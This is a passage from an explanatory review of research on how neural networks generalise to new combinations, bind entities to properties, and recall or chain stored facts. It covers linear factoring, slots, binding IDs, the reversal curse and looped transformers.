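The same cancellation lets an additive decoder draw new pairs of balls, but here it applies to the properties of one object inside the network. It also works for the other two gaps in the grid, because two combinations per value link all the colours and shapes in a single chain. With one combination per value, such as red circles, green squares and blue triangles, no two familiar objects share just a colour or just a shape, so nothing cancels. For ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations determine the remaining 80.

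A classifier must also be able to separate the two terms of the sum. If a change from red to blue moved the vector in the same way as a change from circle to square, a blue circle and a red square would have the same vector. The proof therefore assumes that the directions for colour are independent of those for shape. With the right weights, a linear classifier can then ignore every difference due to shape. If it identifies the colours correctly on the familiar combinations with those weights, it will also do so on all the new ones.

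This result applies only to networks that already have the structure. Uselis and colleagues studied when networks acquire it by measuring how much of the variation in the vectors such a sum could account for, with 1 as a perfect fit. Networks trained on fewer than about 10% of the combinations picked up misleading features. With 10% to 75%, a classifier trained on the full grid could read off both properties, but a sum did not yet fit the vectors well. The fit exceeded 0.8 only above 75%, and accuracy on new combinations then passed 90% in most datasets. Two combinations per value are therefore enough to train a classifier on top of a factored network, but far too few to produce such a network from scratch.

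Pretraining on large image collections might supply the structure in advance. Uselis and colleagues estimated the vectors u_c and u_s for several pretrained models from two combinations per value and used them to classify the rest of the grid. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every dataset, but none was perfect. CLIP, which learns from images with captions, did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on properties related to shape. Pretraining helped these models, but they still needed varied data. When the researchers instead trained a small network on DINOv2's vectors for irregular drawn shapes, it classified 70% of new combinations correctly after training on a quarter of the grid and 95% after training on 93% of it.

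In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that under certain conditions linear factoring is the only way to generalise. They consider linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on a fixed encoder's vectors. The classifiers must be right on every combination and give the same probabilities, whichever permitted training set they learned from. For properties with two values, they prove that the vectors must then factor linearly, and that changes in different properties must be at right angles to one another.

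Uselis and colleagues describe the requirement of identical probabilities as an idealisation. A network could fall short of it and still classify nearly everything correctly. Even so, they found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models partly have the structure, and that the models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

### What slots save and what variety achieves

More varied training data helped much more than slots in the 2026 experiments. With the large answering network and no slots, moving from the hard to the easy split raised accuracy on new types by 30.0 points in CLEVRTex, 16.4 in Super-CLEVR and 6.0 in MOVi-C. DINOv2's slots raised it by at most 12.3, 1.6 and 1.6 points respectively, whichever answering network was used. Variety could also make up for having fewer images, as nearly every model did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the easy split as with all 40,000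 from the medium one.

Slots mainly saved computation and labelled examples. An answering network needed about four times as much computation per training step with DINOv2's patches as with its slots. On the easy split of Super-CLEVR, the large network with patches matched the slot version after 1.5 times as much total computation, and was 3.5 points ahead after three times as much. On the hard split, it was still slightly behind after three times as much. These figures leave out the computation used to train the slots, which took 300,000 steps for each dataset. The saving is therefore clearest when many answering networks can use the same slots.

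The slots' advantage was also greatest when data were scarce. On the easy split of MOVi-C, the small answering network did better with slots than with patches at every training set size from 1,024 images up. The large network did better with patches only when it was trained on all 40,000 images.

Slots help less with new combinations of visual properties than their reputation suggests. This makes sense because slots separate objects from one another but, as Singh and colleagues argued, an ordinary slot still mixes the properties of its object. Wiedemer and colleagues also had to add constraints to Slot Attention before it generalised well to new combinations.

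Linear factoring has the opposite weakness, because a single sum for a whole scene would run into the binding problem. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of properties does not record which object each one belongs to. A scene of several objects seems to need both methods, with slots to keep the objects apart and factored vectors within each slot.

Varied data becomes harder to provide as properties are added, because the number of combinations multiplies with each one. Adding a sixth property with ten values would increase Super-CLEVR's 2,688 object types to 26,880. Larger collections of web images do not necessarily include the missing combinations. Most noun-adjective pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. CLEVR-HOPE gives some reason to think that a well-chosen subset of combinations is enough, at least when a few properties vary independently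 and each has several values.

Apart from the photographs in MPI3D, the images in these experiments are mostly rendered or drawn, with a few properties that the experimenters control. Backgrounds may not matter much, since replacing those in MOVi-C with unfamiliar ones hardly changed the results.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all the experiments recombine the properties of a single object. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes this from recombining whole objects, and notes that how well object-based world models handle unseen combinations of objects is still relatively understudied. Dittadi and colleagues did test models on scenes with more objects than in training. The models still separated the objects fairly well, but the objects' properties became harder to read. SVIB comes closest to the example of the two balls, because its models have to apply a familiar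 rule to unfamiliar objects. But both objects in its training scenes always follow the rule, whereas the blue ball in the example never touched an edge.

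## How do language and vision-language models keep several entities apart?

Slot-based models give each object its own vector, but a transformer trained on text has no slots. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector per token in each layer. If it receives "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", it has to tie Ann to pie and Pete to jam. Training fixed the weights before this text arrived, so they can't store these pairs, and attention has to write them into the token vectors. In most language models a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the pairing of Ann with pie can be written into the vector for "pie" but not into the earlier vector for "Ann".

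Vision-language models have the same problem with images. A vision network turns the image into patch vectors, which the language model receives along with the words of a question. One object usually covers several patches and has no vector of its own.

### Swapping activations

A model can contain information without using it, so researchers use *activation swapping* to find out which information it uses to answer. They run the model on two texts, copy a vector from the second run into the first, let the first run continue and see how the answer changes.

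Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used this method on short texts about people and countries. Suppose that in the first text Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and in the second Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Peru. The experimenter copies the vectors at "Italy" over those at "France" and changes nothing else. When asked where Alice lives, the model now answers Rome, and for Bob it still answers Bangkok. The copied vectors must have tied Italy to the first person in the text, whoever that was, because a link to Carol in particular would have left Alice without a city.

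### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a matching label, a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair. To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country whose label matches hers. In symbols,

vector for France = f(France) + b_1

vector for Thailand = f(Thailand) + b_2

where f gives the content of the word, and b_1 and b_2 are the labels for the first and second pair. The names have corresponding labels of their own. To estimate b_2 − b_1, the researchers averaged the difference between the second country's vector and the first's over many texts, so that the countries themselves cancelled out. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should exchange the two labels and reverse the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, judged by the original text, for LLaMA, a language model with about 30 billion weights.

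| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Those of the countries | 0 | 3 |
| Those of the people | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Exchanging one set of labels reversed nearly every answer, and exchanging both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors in place of the labels had almost no effect.

Unlike Smolensky's tensor products, this scheme needs only addition, because each word still has a separate vector.

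Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large model from two families, and labels taken from one task also worked in others. In one task, however, they found a model using a different mechanism. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to texts with several relations. It describes a grid with one index for the entity and another for the relation, so that "table" and "manufactured in" together select the cell that holds "Australia".

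The labels lie on a continuous range, and the model has trouble distinguishing labels that are close together. This matters little with two pairs but could matter a lot with twenty.

### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed a swap that separates three ways of finding an answer in a longer list:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
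| Pair 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | Tea | Pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the vector of the last token from the second run into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If this vector means "the second pair", the first run should now produce "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the run should produce "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the run should produce "pie". They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

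They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on two tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten of their tasks. They found all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups close to the one that the copied position indicated, which suggests that the position information there was only approximate.

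The other two mechanisms make up for this, and which one matters more depends on the question. For "What does Tim love?", the vector for "tea" can contain information about Tim, so the model can search for it by his name. For "Who loves tea?", the vector for "Tim" contains nothing about tea, because "tea" comes later, so the model first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from elsewhere.

A pointer to a word is hard to tell from the word itself, so the researchers also tested an answer, such as "cod", that appeared only in the second run. When they copied the vector from the second run into the first at the usual layer, the first run did not produce "cod", because the word was not there to be retrieved. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the first run did produce "cod".

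To see how well the three mechanisms explain the model's behaviour together, they fitted a formula to the results of many swaps. If the copied vector indicates group p by position, group l by partner word and group r by pointer, the score for group i is

score_i = w_pos · N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

N is a bell-shaped curve centred on p, and its width σ_p can vary along the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from the data. The table shows how closely the resulting probabilities matched those of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on one task, with 1 being a perfect match. In that task, each group had three words, and the question could ask for any of them.

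| Version of the formula | First word | Middle word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the partner word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exactly one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chances for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula reaches 95% agreement, compared with 44% for exact position, the view that earlier research had favoured. Much of this improvement comes from letting the position be vague, as the fourth row shows, and the partner word and the pointer supply the rest. The 95% measures how similar two sets of probabilities are, not the share of answers that the formula predicts correctly.

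An equivariant network would treat the fourth pair and the fourteenth alike. These models retrieve a pair differently when it moves to the middle of the list, although its position has nothing to do with what Ann loves, so their knowledge is not fully independent of the slot. This need not cause mistakes. In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so vague positional information does no harm while one of the others is strong. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the partner word had less influence and position became still vaguer, especially in the first half of the text. They suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long documents.

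*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured recall directly, by recording how many pairs it took for accuracy to fall below the midpoint between its single-pair level and chance. In the older Pythia family, the number stayed between three and six as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion weights. A more recent Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights reached 24, the most the test could measure. All the models were small by current standards, so these are not the limits of the leading models of 2026.

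### Two people in one vector

A single token in a sentence can also belong to two pairings. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." They then asked who prepared or consumed what. "Food" is paired with both Alice, who prepares it, and Bob, who consumes it.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the words themselves were not the difficulty. The pass mark needs to be high, because a model can score 75% by storing only one of the two pairings for each object and guessing the other.

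Bogdan and Lindsey also examined what Qwen3-32B stores when it reads descriptions of several characters in turn. The vectors for one character's description encode both that character's traits and the previous character's, in nearly unrelated directions. They call these two codes "slots", although both are in the same vector. Changing the code for the previous character affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had no effect when the model had to name the tall character. That code also contained the information about who was tall, but the model took its answer from the tall character's own tokens.

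### Keeping track of changes

SCOFF updates an object file at every time step. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that language models do not make similar updates in their token vectors as they read about a changing scene. Each text in the study described the contents of seven boxes, then described objects being put in, taken out or moved, and ended with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the".

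Simple classifiers were trained to read the boxes' contents from the vector of the last token in CodeLlama-13B. They could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in the requested box (chance was about 50%), but their accuracy stayed below 30% when they had to say which box each object was in (chance was about 12%). The model seems to collect the relevant facts only once the question specifies a box. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) likewise concludes that models reread a pairing from its source when it is needed.

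When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a tag that suppresses "jar" as an answer in general, instead of deleting the jar from that box. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict several kinds of error, confirmed that the errors occur, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. The tag should be a particular problem when there are two instances of one type, since removing one jar could hide another jar in a different box.

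Other models do pass updated pairings along. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that carries the new pairing forward and uses it when the question arrives. (An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.)

A model can also track entities well without keeping a complete record of the scene. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared models with 48 people at tracking entities in natural stories. A model with 410 million weights already matched the participants, and contemporary models far exceeded them.

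### Position codes in images

The natural label for an object in an image is its location. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion weights, labels objects this way. In their main task, the model had to complete a description of an image by naming the one object the description left out.

Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the description begins "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue". In a second image, the objects have swapped places, so the blue circle, which is still to be described, is on the left. Assouel and colleagues copied the output of certain attention heads at the last word from the run on the second image into the run on the first. This pushed the answer towards "red", the colour of the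 object on the left in the first image. The copied output therefore encoded the object's location rather than its colour or shape. Heads in slightly later layers use this location to fetch the object's features.

In another experiment, the model saw four objects of different shapes and colours in a grid and had to give the colour of a named shape. The researchers swapped the location codes of two objects by adding and subtracting an average difference, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with binding IDs. When they did this in the layers that fetch features, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. Assouel and colleagues call the codes symbol-like because they work regardless of what is at the location.

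The codes are less reliable when objects share features. In a 3 × 3 grid where every object had its own colour and shape, the model named the missing object correctly 99% of the time. When the nine objects combined only three colours and three shapes, accuracy fell to 89%. In a 4 × 4 grid, the same kind of change reduced accuracy from 79% to 59%.

The location codes were also weaker in the images with shared features. The researchers replaced the vector that contained the code with the average vector from easier images with the target in the same location. Accuracy rose to 94% in the smaller grid and 70% in the larger one, recovering about half of the lost accuracy. Weak location codes are therefore one cause of the errors. They are probably not the only cause, because half of the gap remained even though the replacement in effect supplied the target's location.

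### Interference and a remedy

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, attribute failures to keep objects apart to interference between overlapping codes. If the code for a green T is built from a code for green and a code for T, it overlaps with the codes for a green L and a red T. A model looking for the green T may then attend to the others. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the similarities between the vectors for different objects fitted this pattern with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.63 for the alternative, in which each combination has a separate code. The model's attention also went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target.

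Separate codes would avoid the interference, but then nothing learned about green Ts would help with green Ls. Haputhanthri and colleagues kept the overlapping codes and trained the model to deal with one object at a time, writing down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to answer immediately.

In one task, the models had to say whether an image contained a particular object, such as a blue H. Both kinds of model learned this almost perfectly with one such object per image. When the test images contained several such objects, which should make the task easier, only the model that pointed to objects still did well. In another task, the models learned to count up to ten objects and then had to count 11 to 15. The pointing model generalised well, while the direct model's accuracy dropped to 0%.

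The first comparison is better evidence about binding than the counting task, where no correct answer in training was above ten. Training may have taught the direct model never to give a larger number, whereas the pointing model could take its total from the numbered list it had just written. The pointing model also did better on photographs, although both models had trouble there even with familiar numbers of objects.

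Pointing changes how a model attends to an image. Molmo-7B, a model trained to point, attended to one object at a time as it wrote each object's coordinates. When the experimenters replaced the attention pattern for an early object with that for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. It had in effect acquired one slot per step, distinguished by order. However, the training used lists of coordinates generated specially for each task, which would be hard to provide for every task a model might face.

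### Two of the same kind

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used distinct names and objects in each list, so their results do not show how a model handles two people called Ann. Their account suggests that this would be harder, because a search by name would find both Anns and the model would have to rely more on position, which it represents only vaguely in the middle of the list. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examines a related problem, in which "Obama" may mean Barack or Michelle. In that case the model can use general knowledge about two famous people, which it would not have for two invented Anns.

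A vision transformer, like Slot Attention, can separate identical patches only by their position codes. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a classifier to judge from two patch vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. On DINOv2's vectors it was right 90.2% of the time, against 72.6% for always answering "different". They also tested an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers distinguished the identical cars, but the later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. This may be why slot models that use DINO's last layer sometimes put two dogs into one slot.

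A high average score can also hide a weakness over longer distances. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens as the patches get further apart, and that models confuse separate objects of the same class more readily than objects of different classes.

The later layers do keep individuals apart, but in another form. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) compared pairs of patches from one individual with pairs from two individuals of the same category, matched for distance and direction. In all eight vision transformers tested, the best measure of where patches directed their attention separated individuals better than the patches' contents did. For each patch i, the study computed the average location from which it draws information,

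address_i = Σ_j a_ij p_j

where a_ij is the share of attention that patch i gives to patch j, and p_j is the location of patch j. Different parts of one person tended to have the same address. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own address, and moving one copy moved its address while the other's hardly changed.

Grouping patches by the part of their queries that helps set this address scored 61.5% for matching the true individuals, where 100% is perfect. Grouping them by DINOv2's final vectors scored 28.9%. These scores count only patches that belong to objects, so they don't measure how well objects are separated from the background.

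Vision-language models still mix up instances of the same type in photographs. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 9,580 questions about rows of three to six similar things, such as cars or cups, that mostly differed in colour. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the answer for a different object in the row in 5.8% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-Plus in 9.3%. The five open models did so in 13.7% to 34.0% of cases.

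Between 77% and 85% of these mix-ups involved an immediate neighbour. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of competition between neighbouring objects, but most groups had only three members, so choosing another member at random would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time. Some questions also made the error more likely by mentioning a neighbour's colour, as in "What color is the car to the right of the red car?"

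## Can a transformer use a fact in a role or at a depth where it was not learned?

A language model that finds "Ann loves pie" in its prompt can usually answer both "What does Ann love?" and "Who loves pie?". Facts learned in training, which are stored in the model's weights, are less flexible. How the training text presented a fact limits how the model can use it later. A model may recall a fact about someone when the question contains that person's name but not when the name is the answer. It may also recall a fact when asked for it directly but fail to use it as a step towards a longer answer.

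### Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A", a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

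| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

For reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. The training data also included facts about other people in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed. Neither this nor changing the model's size helped.

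GPT-4 had a similar gap with real people. When asked about 1,000 popular celebrities, it named a parent 79% of the time but identified the child from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This evidence is weaker because Berglund and colleagues could not check the order in which the training text mentioned each pair. GPT-4 easily reverses such a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure does not come from a general inability to make the inference.

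*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test must reverse the relation as well as the names. For example, the reverse of "X is the mother of Tom Cruise" is "Tom Cruise is the son of X". A model that only swapped the names would wrongly say that Tom Cruise is the mother of X.

### One person, two codes

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the model fails to connect two representations of the same person. When the input contains "Tom Smith", the lower layers combine the tokens into a vector for that person. To produce "Tom Smith" as an answer, the upper layers build a vector that the output weights can turn into the name. Nothing in the design makes these two vectors alike. The sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" therefore links Tom-as-subject to Mary-as-answer, but answering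 "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" needs a link from Mary-as-subject to Tom-as-answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised the same objection to separate features for John-as-lover and John-as-beloved.

To test this, Wang and Sun first replaced each person's name with a single learned vector and trained standard transformers to pick the right person. The training data contained one group's relationships in both directions and a second group's in only one. On the missing directions, the models achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Wang and Sun then gave each person a first and a last name, with each part shared by ten people, and trained the models to predict the next token as usual. With these names, accuracy was 0.0%, whatever the number of layers.

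They suspected a second cause, which they call entanglement. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β list how active the hidden units are when the model reads their names. If both people occur in the same training step, gradient descent changes a by

Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction that a needs, and the second comes from the correction to b. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α · β is 1, so b's correction has half the weight of a's own. Similar names tend to activate the same units, so learning about one Smith disturbs what the model has stored about another.

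Wang and Sun's remedy has two parts, one for each cause. The first trains the model to predict the vector that its own lower layers would compute on reading the answer's name, instead of predicting the next token. This pushes the two codes to agree. Shallow models then reversed many of the facts, but deeper ones did worse and could score near zero when 20 people shared each part of a name. The second part is a *memory layer*, which in effect gives each full name a separate entry. Adding it improved the results greatly, while widening the ordinary layers to about the same number of weights helped only a little. Models with the memory layer but without the new objective still failed, so the mismatch between codes seems to be the main obstacle.

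These experiments support the explanation of the failure more strongly than the proposed fix. Wang and Sun had to specify in advance where in the network a person's vector forms. The memory layer also assumes that every name refers to a different person, so it would hinder the model if one person had two names.

### What the training asks for

A rival explanation is that the training objective causes the failure. Training on sentences in which a comes before b raises the probability of b given a, but does not train the model to predict a given b. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, a language model that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in a blank using the words on both sides. They used the same kind of invented people, with the name first in training.

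| Model | Objective | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next token | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Fill in the blank | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next token | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Fill in the blank | 63.3 | 74.0 |

The same network passes or fails reversal tests depending on its training objective. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the reversal curse to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, because training on both orders nearly removed it.

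But filling in blanks may just teach each fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two objectives of this kind. Models trained on them scored between 16.7% and 100% on reversed facts from three datasets, but every score fell to 0% when the name at the start of the sentence was never blanked out. In the models that succeeded, the internal vector for a fact was far from the vector for its reverse. A linear classifier found no consistent change that turned one into the other, although it could have missed a more complicated connection. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries. If so, a model needs a second entry for the reversed fact because of the mismatch between codes, and it lacks that entry when the training objective doesn't teach it.

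A model trained to predict the next token can learn reversal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised the success of a model with one billion weights on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

Leading models still have trouble with reversed questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not recall 25–33%.

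Reversed questions were harder to answer than direct ones, but not when the model could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversed fact is present but hard to retrieve. A simpler explanation may be that the list lets the model use the fact in the direction it learned. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is on the list, the model can retrieve where Oasis first played.

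### The same problem across layers

To immediately complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to find John Lennon, the *bridge*, and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. In an ordinary transformer, the earlier layers find the bridge and the later ones use it. Each layer has its own weights, so the later layers need their own copy of the fact about Lennon's wife. If the training text only stated that fact by itself, the model may store it only in the early layers, which it has already passed when the second step begins. The same problem occurred with slots in the two-ball example, where only the weights for one ball learned about edges.

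The remedy is also the same. A *looped transformer* applies one block of layers f several times, so that each pass takes the previous pass's result as its input:

h^(r+1) = f(h^(r))

Any fact that the first pass can look up is then available to the second.

### 40,000 facts

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on invented facts. They linked 2,000 entities through 200 relations to make 40,000 facts, each of the form "entity, relation, entity". The models trained on every fact by itself and on 273,600 two-step examples built from a random 95% of the facts. The hardest test used nearly 2,000 two-step questions built from the remaining 5%, so the models had learned both facts in each question but had never combined either with another fact during training.

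All the looped models used a block of four layers. Applying the block once gives an ordinary four-layer transformer, which failed completely on the 5%. The model that applied it twice learned to combine those facts after about 7,000 epochs, or runs through the training data. The model that applied it four times took about 2,000 epochs and less computing time overall.

The model with four passes learned in three stages:

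1. It memorised the training examples within roughly 100 epochs.
2. Much later, it began to answer new questions about facts that it had practised combining.
3. Only when it did this almost perfectly did it begin to combine the remaining 5%.

Researchers call such late improvement *grokking*. To see what changed inside a two-pass model, Kohli and colleagues applied its output layer to the intermediate vectors and recorded which entity each would produce. In the first stage, the final answer appeared but the bridge did not appear reliably, which suggests the model had memorised answers. In the second stage, the bridge appeared first and then the answer, but only for the practised facts. In the third stage, this also happened for the 5%.

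The two-pass model does twice as much computation as a four-layer transformer, and that alone might explain its success. To test this, Kohli and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with eight separate layers, which matched the two-pass model's computation and had twice as many layer weights to store facts in. It went through the first two stages but never reached the third, however long it was trained. On questions about the 5%, the bridge appeared only at about the seventh layer, and the final answer never appeared. This is good evidence that the two-pass model succeeded because of its shared weights and not its depth.

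### The right entity in the wrong form

Kohli and colleagues provided about seven two-step examples per fact and left few facts out of those examples. A harder test in *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two separate groups of 500 entities, with 5,000 facts about each group. Training included 10,000 two-step examples about the first group and none about the second. A plain looped model then correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group but 8.3% of those about the second.

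The model completed the first step correctly in both groups, giving the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 after one pass. But the vector that represented the bridge differed from the input vector the model uses when it reads that entity's name. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. When Fu and colleagues mixed the two vectors in roughly equal parts between the passes, both scores rose to nearly 100% without further training. The difference between the vectors resembles the mismatch Wang and Sun describe between an entity as subject and the same entity as answer.

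DiscoLoop builds the correction into the model. Between passes, it adds to each vector h a blend of the input vectors E_v of all tokens, weighted by the probability p_v that h gives to each (a step that rescales the blend is left out here):

h ← h + α Σ_v p_v(h) E_v

If h gives John Lennon a probability of almost 1, the blend is almost exactly Lennon's input vector. DiscoLoop scored nearly 100% on both groups, and about 95% on the second group when the facts were in simple English.

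Small changes in the setup can undo this success. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) put the same kind of facts into short sentences, with two two-step sentences for each fact in the first group. An ordinary transformer, a plain looped one and DiscoLoop all scored at most 1.2% on the second group, and doubling the number of two-step sentences did not help. According to Zhang and Chen, DiscoLoop failed because its second pass could copy the first pass's answer, so these examples stopped training the second pass to look up facts.

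Their own design, Baton, passes the bridge on as an input vector, and two of its three versions block the copying. Those two answered nearly all the questions correctly when training scored only the final answer. When training scored every token, as it does for language models, one of the two never learned to combine the second group's facts. The other reached an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49%. It could still recall both facts and usually found the bridge, but it often failed to use the bridge in the second step. Zhang and Chen do not know why. Their models have only about 3.4 million weights, but the decline is a reason for caution about adding loops to full-sized language models.

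### Longer chains

A looped model can run more passes in use than in training, which may let it follow longer chains of facts. Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 12 facts, and with extra passes the best of them could follow chains of up to 19. In another experiment, a model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of four facts, but then learned chains of up to 19 with few more steps.

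Extra passes eventually make the answers worse, a problem researchers call *overthinking*. The right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows at first and then shrinks with further passes. Varying the number of passes during training slowed this decline but did not prevent it.

In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to handle chains of 80, but they were using only the last few relations, which almost determined the answer. Kohli and colleagues then made every relation a one-to-one mapping, so that the answer depended on the whole chain. The figure of 19 comes from this stricter version.

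Liang, Jin and Pan (*Beyond the Training Horizon*, 2026) investigated why looped models fail on long chains. They trained two designs on chains of up to 11 steps. In one, from Kohli and colleagues, the model works out one entity after another at successive positions in the input. On chains of 29 steps, the probability of the correct entity peaked at 0.98 for step 5 but at only 0.71 for step 16.

After further passes, a vector could still be read as the right entity 97% of the time, but the model's score for the next step fell from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one fixed correction vector raised the score to 0.70. As in Fu and colleagues' experiment, the vector still encoded the right entity, but in a form that the shared weights could not use.

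Neither design reliably recovers from a mistake, so each further step adds to the risk of a wrong answer.

Liang and colleagues also found that models could reach correct answers without following every step. In one task, the model had to repeatedly multiply a number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. Multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 leaves a remainder of 30, so the rest of the calculation is the same for both numbers. On tasks with such steps, the models could give the right final answer even though many of the earlier results were barely readable inside them.

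### Writing the steps out

An ordinary language model can also use its layers twice, by writing. It produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of its input. Asked about the performer's spouse, it can first write "The performer is John Lennon". The name then enters the first layer like any other word, and every layer processes it. With F as the whole stack of layers,

first step = F(question)

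second step = F(question, first step)

When a model writes out the bridge, the entity that links two facts, the same weights carry out both steps, so the second step can use a fact stored only in the early layers. The bridge also enters the second step as an ordinary input vector. DiscoLoop and Baton try to achieve this without having the model write anything.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes this difference in full-sized models, including GPT-4o, after further training on invented facts. The models answered two-step questions well when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they failed to combine two invented facts. They could succeed when one of the two facts was real, possibly because their original training text had used that fact in many different contexts.

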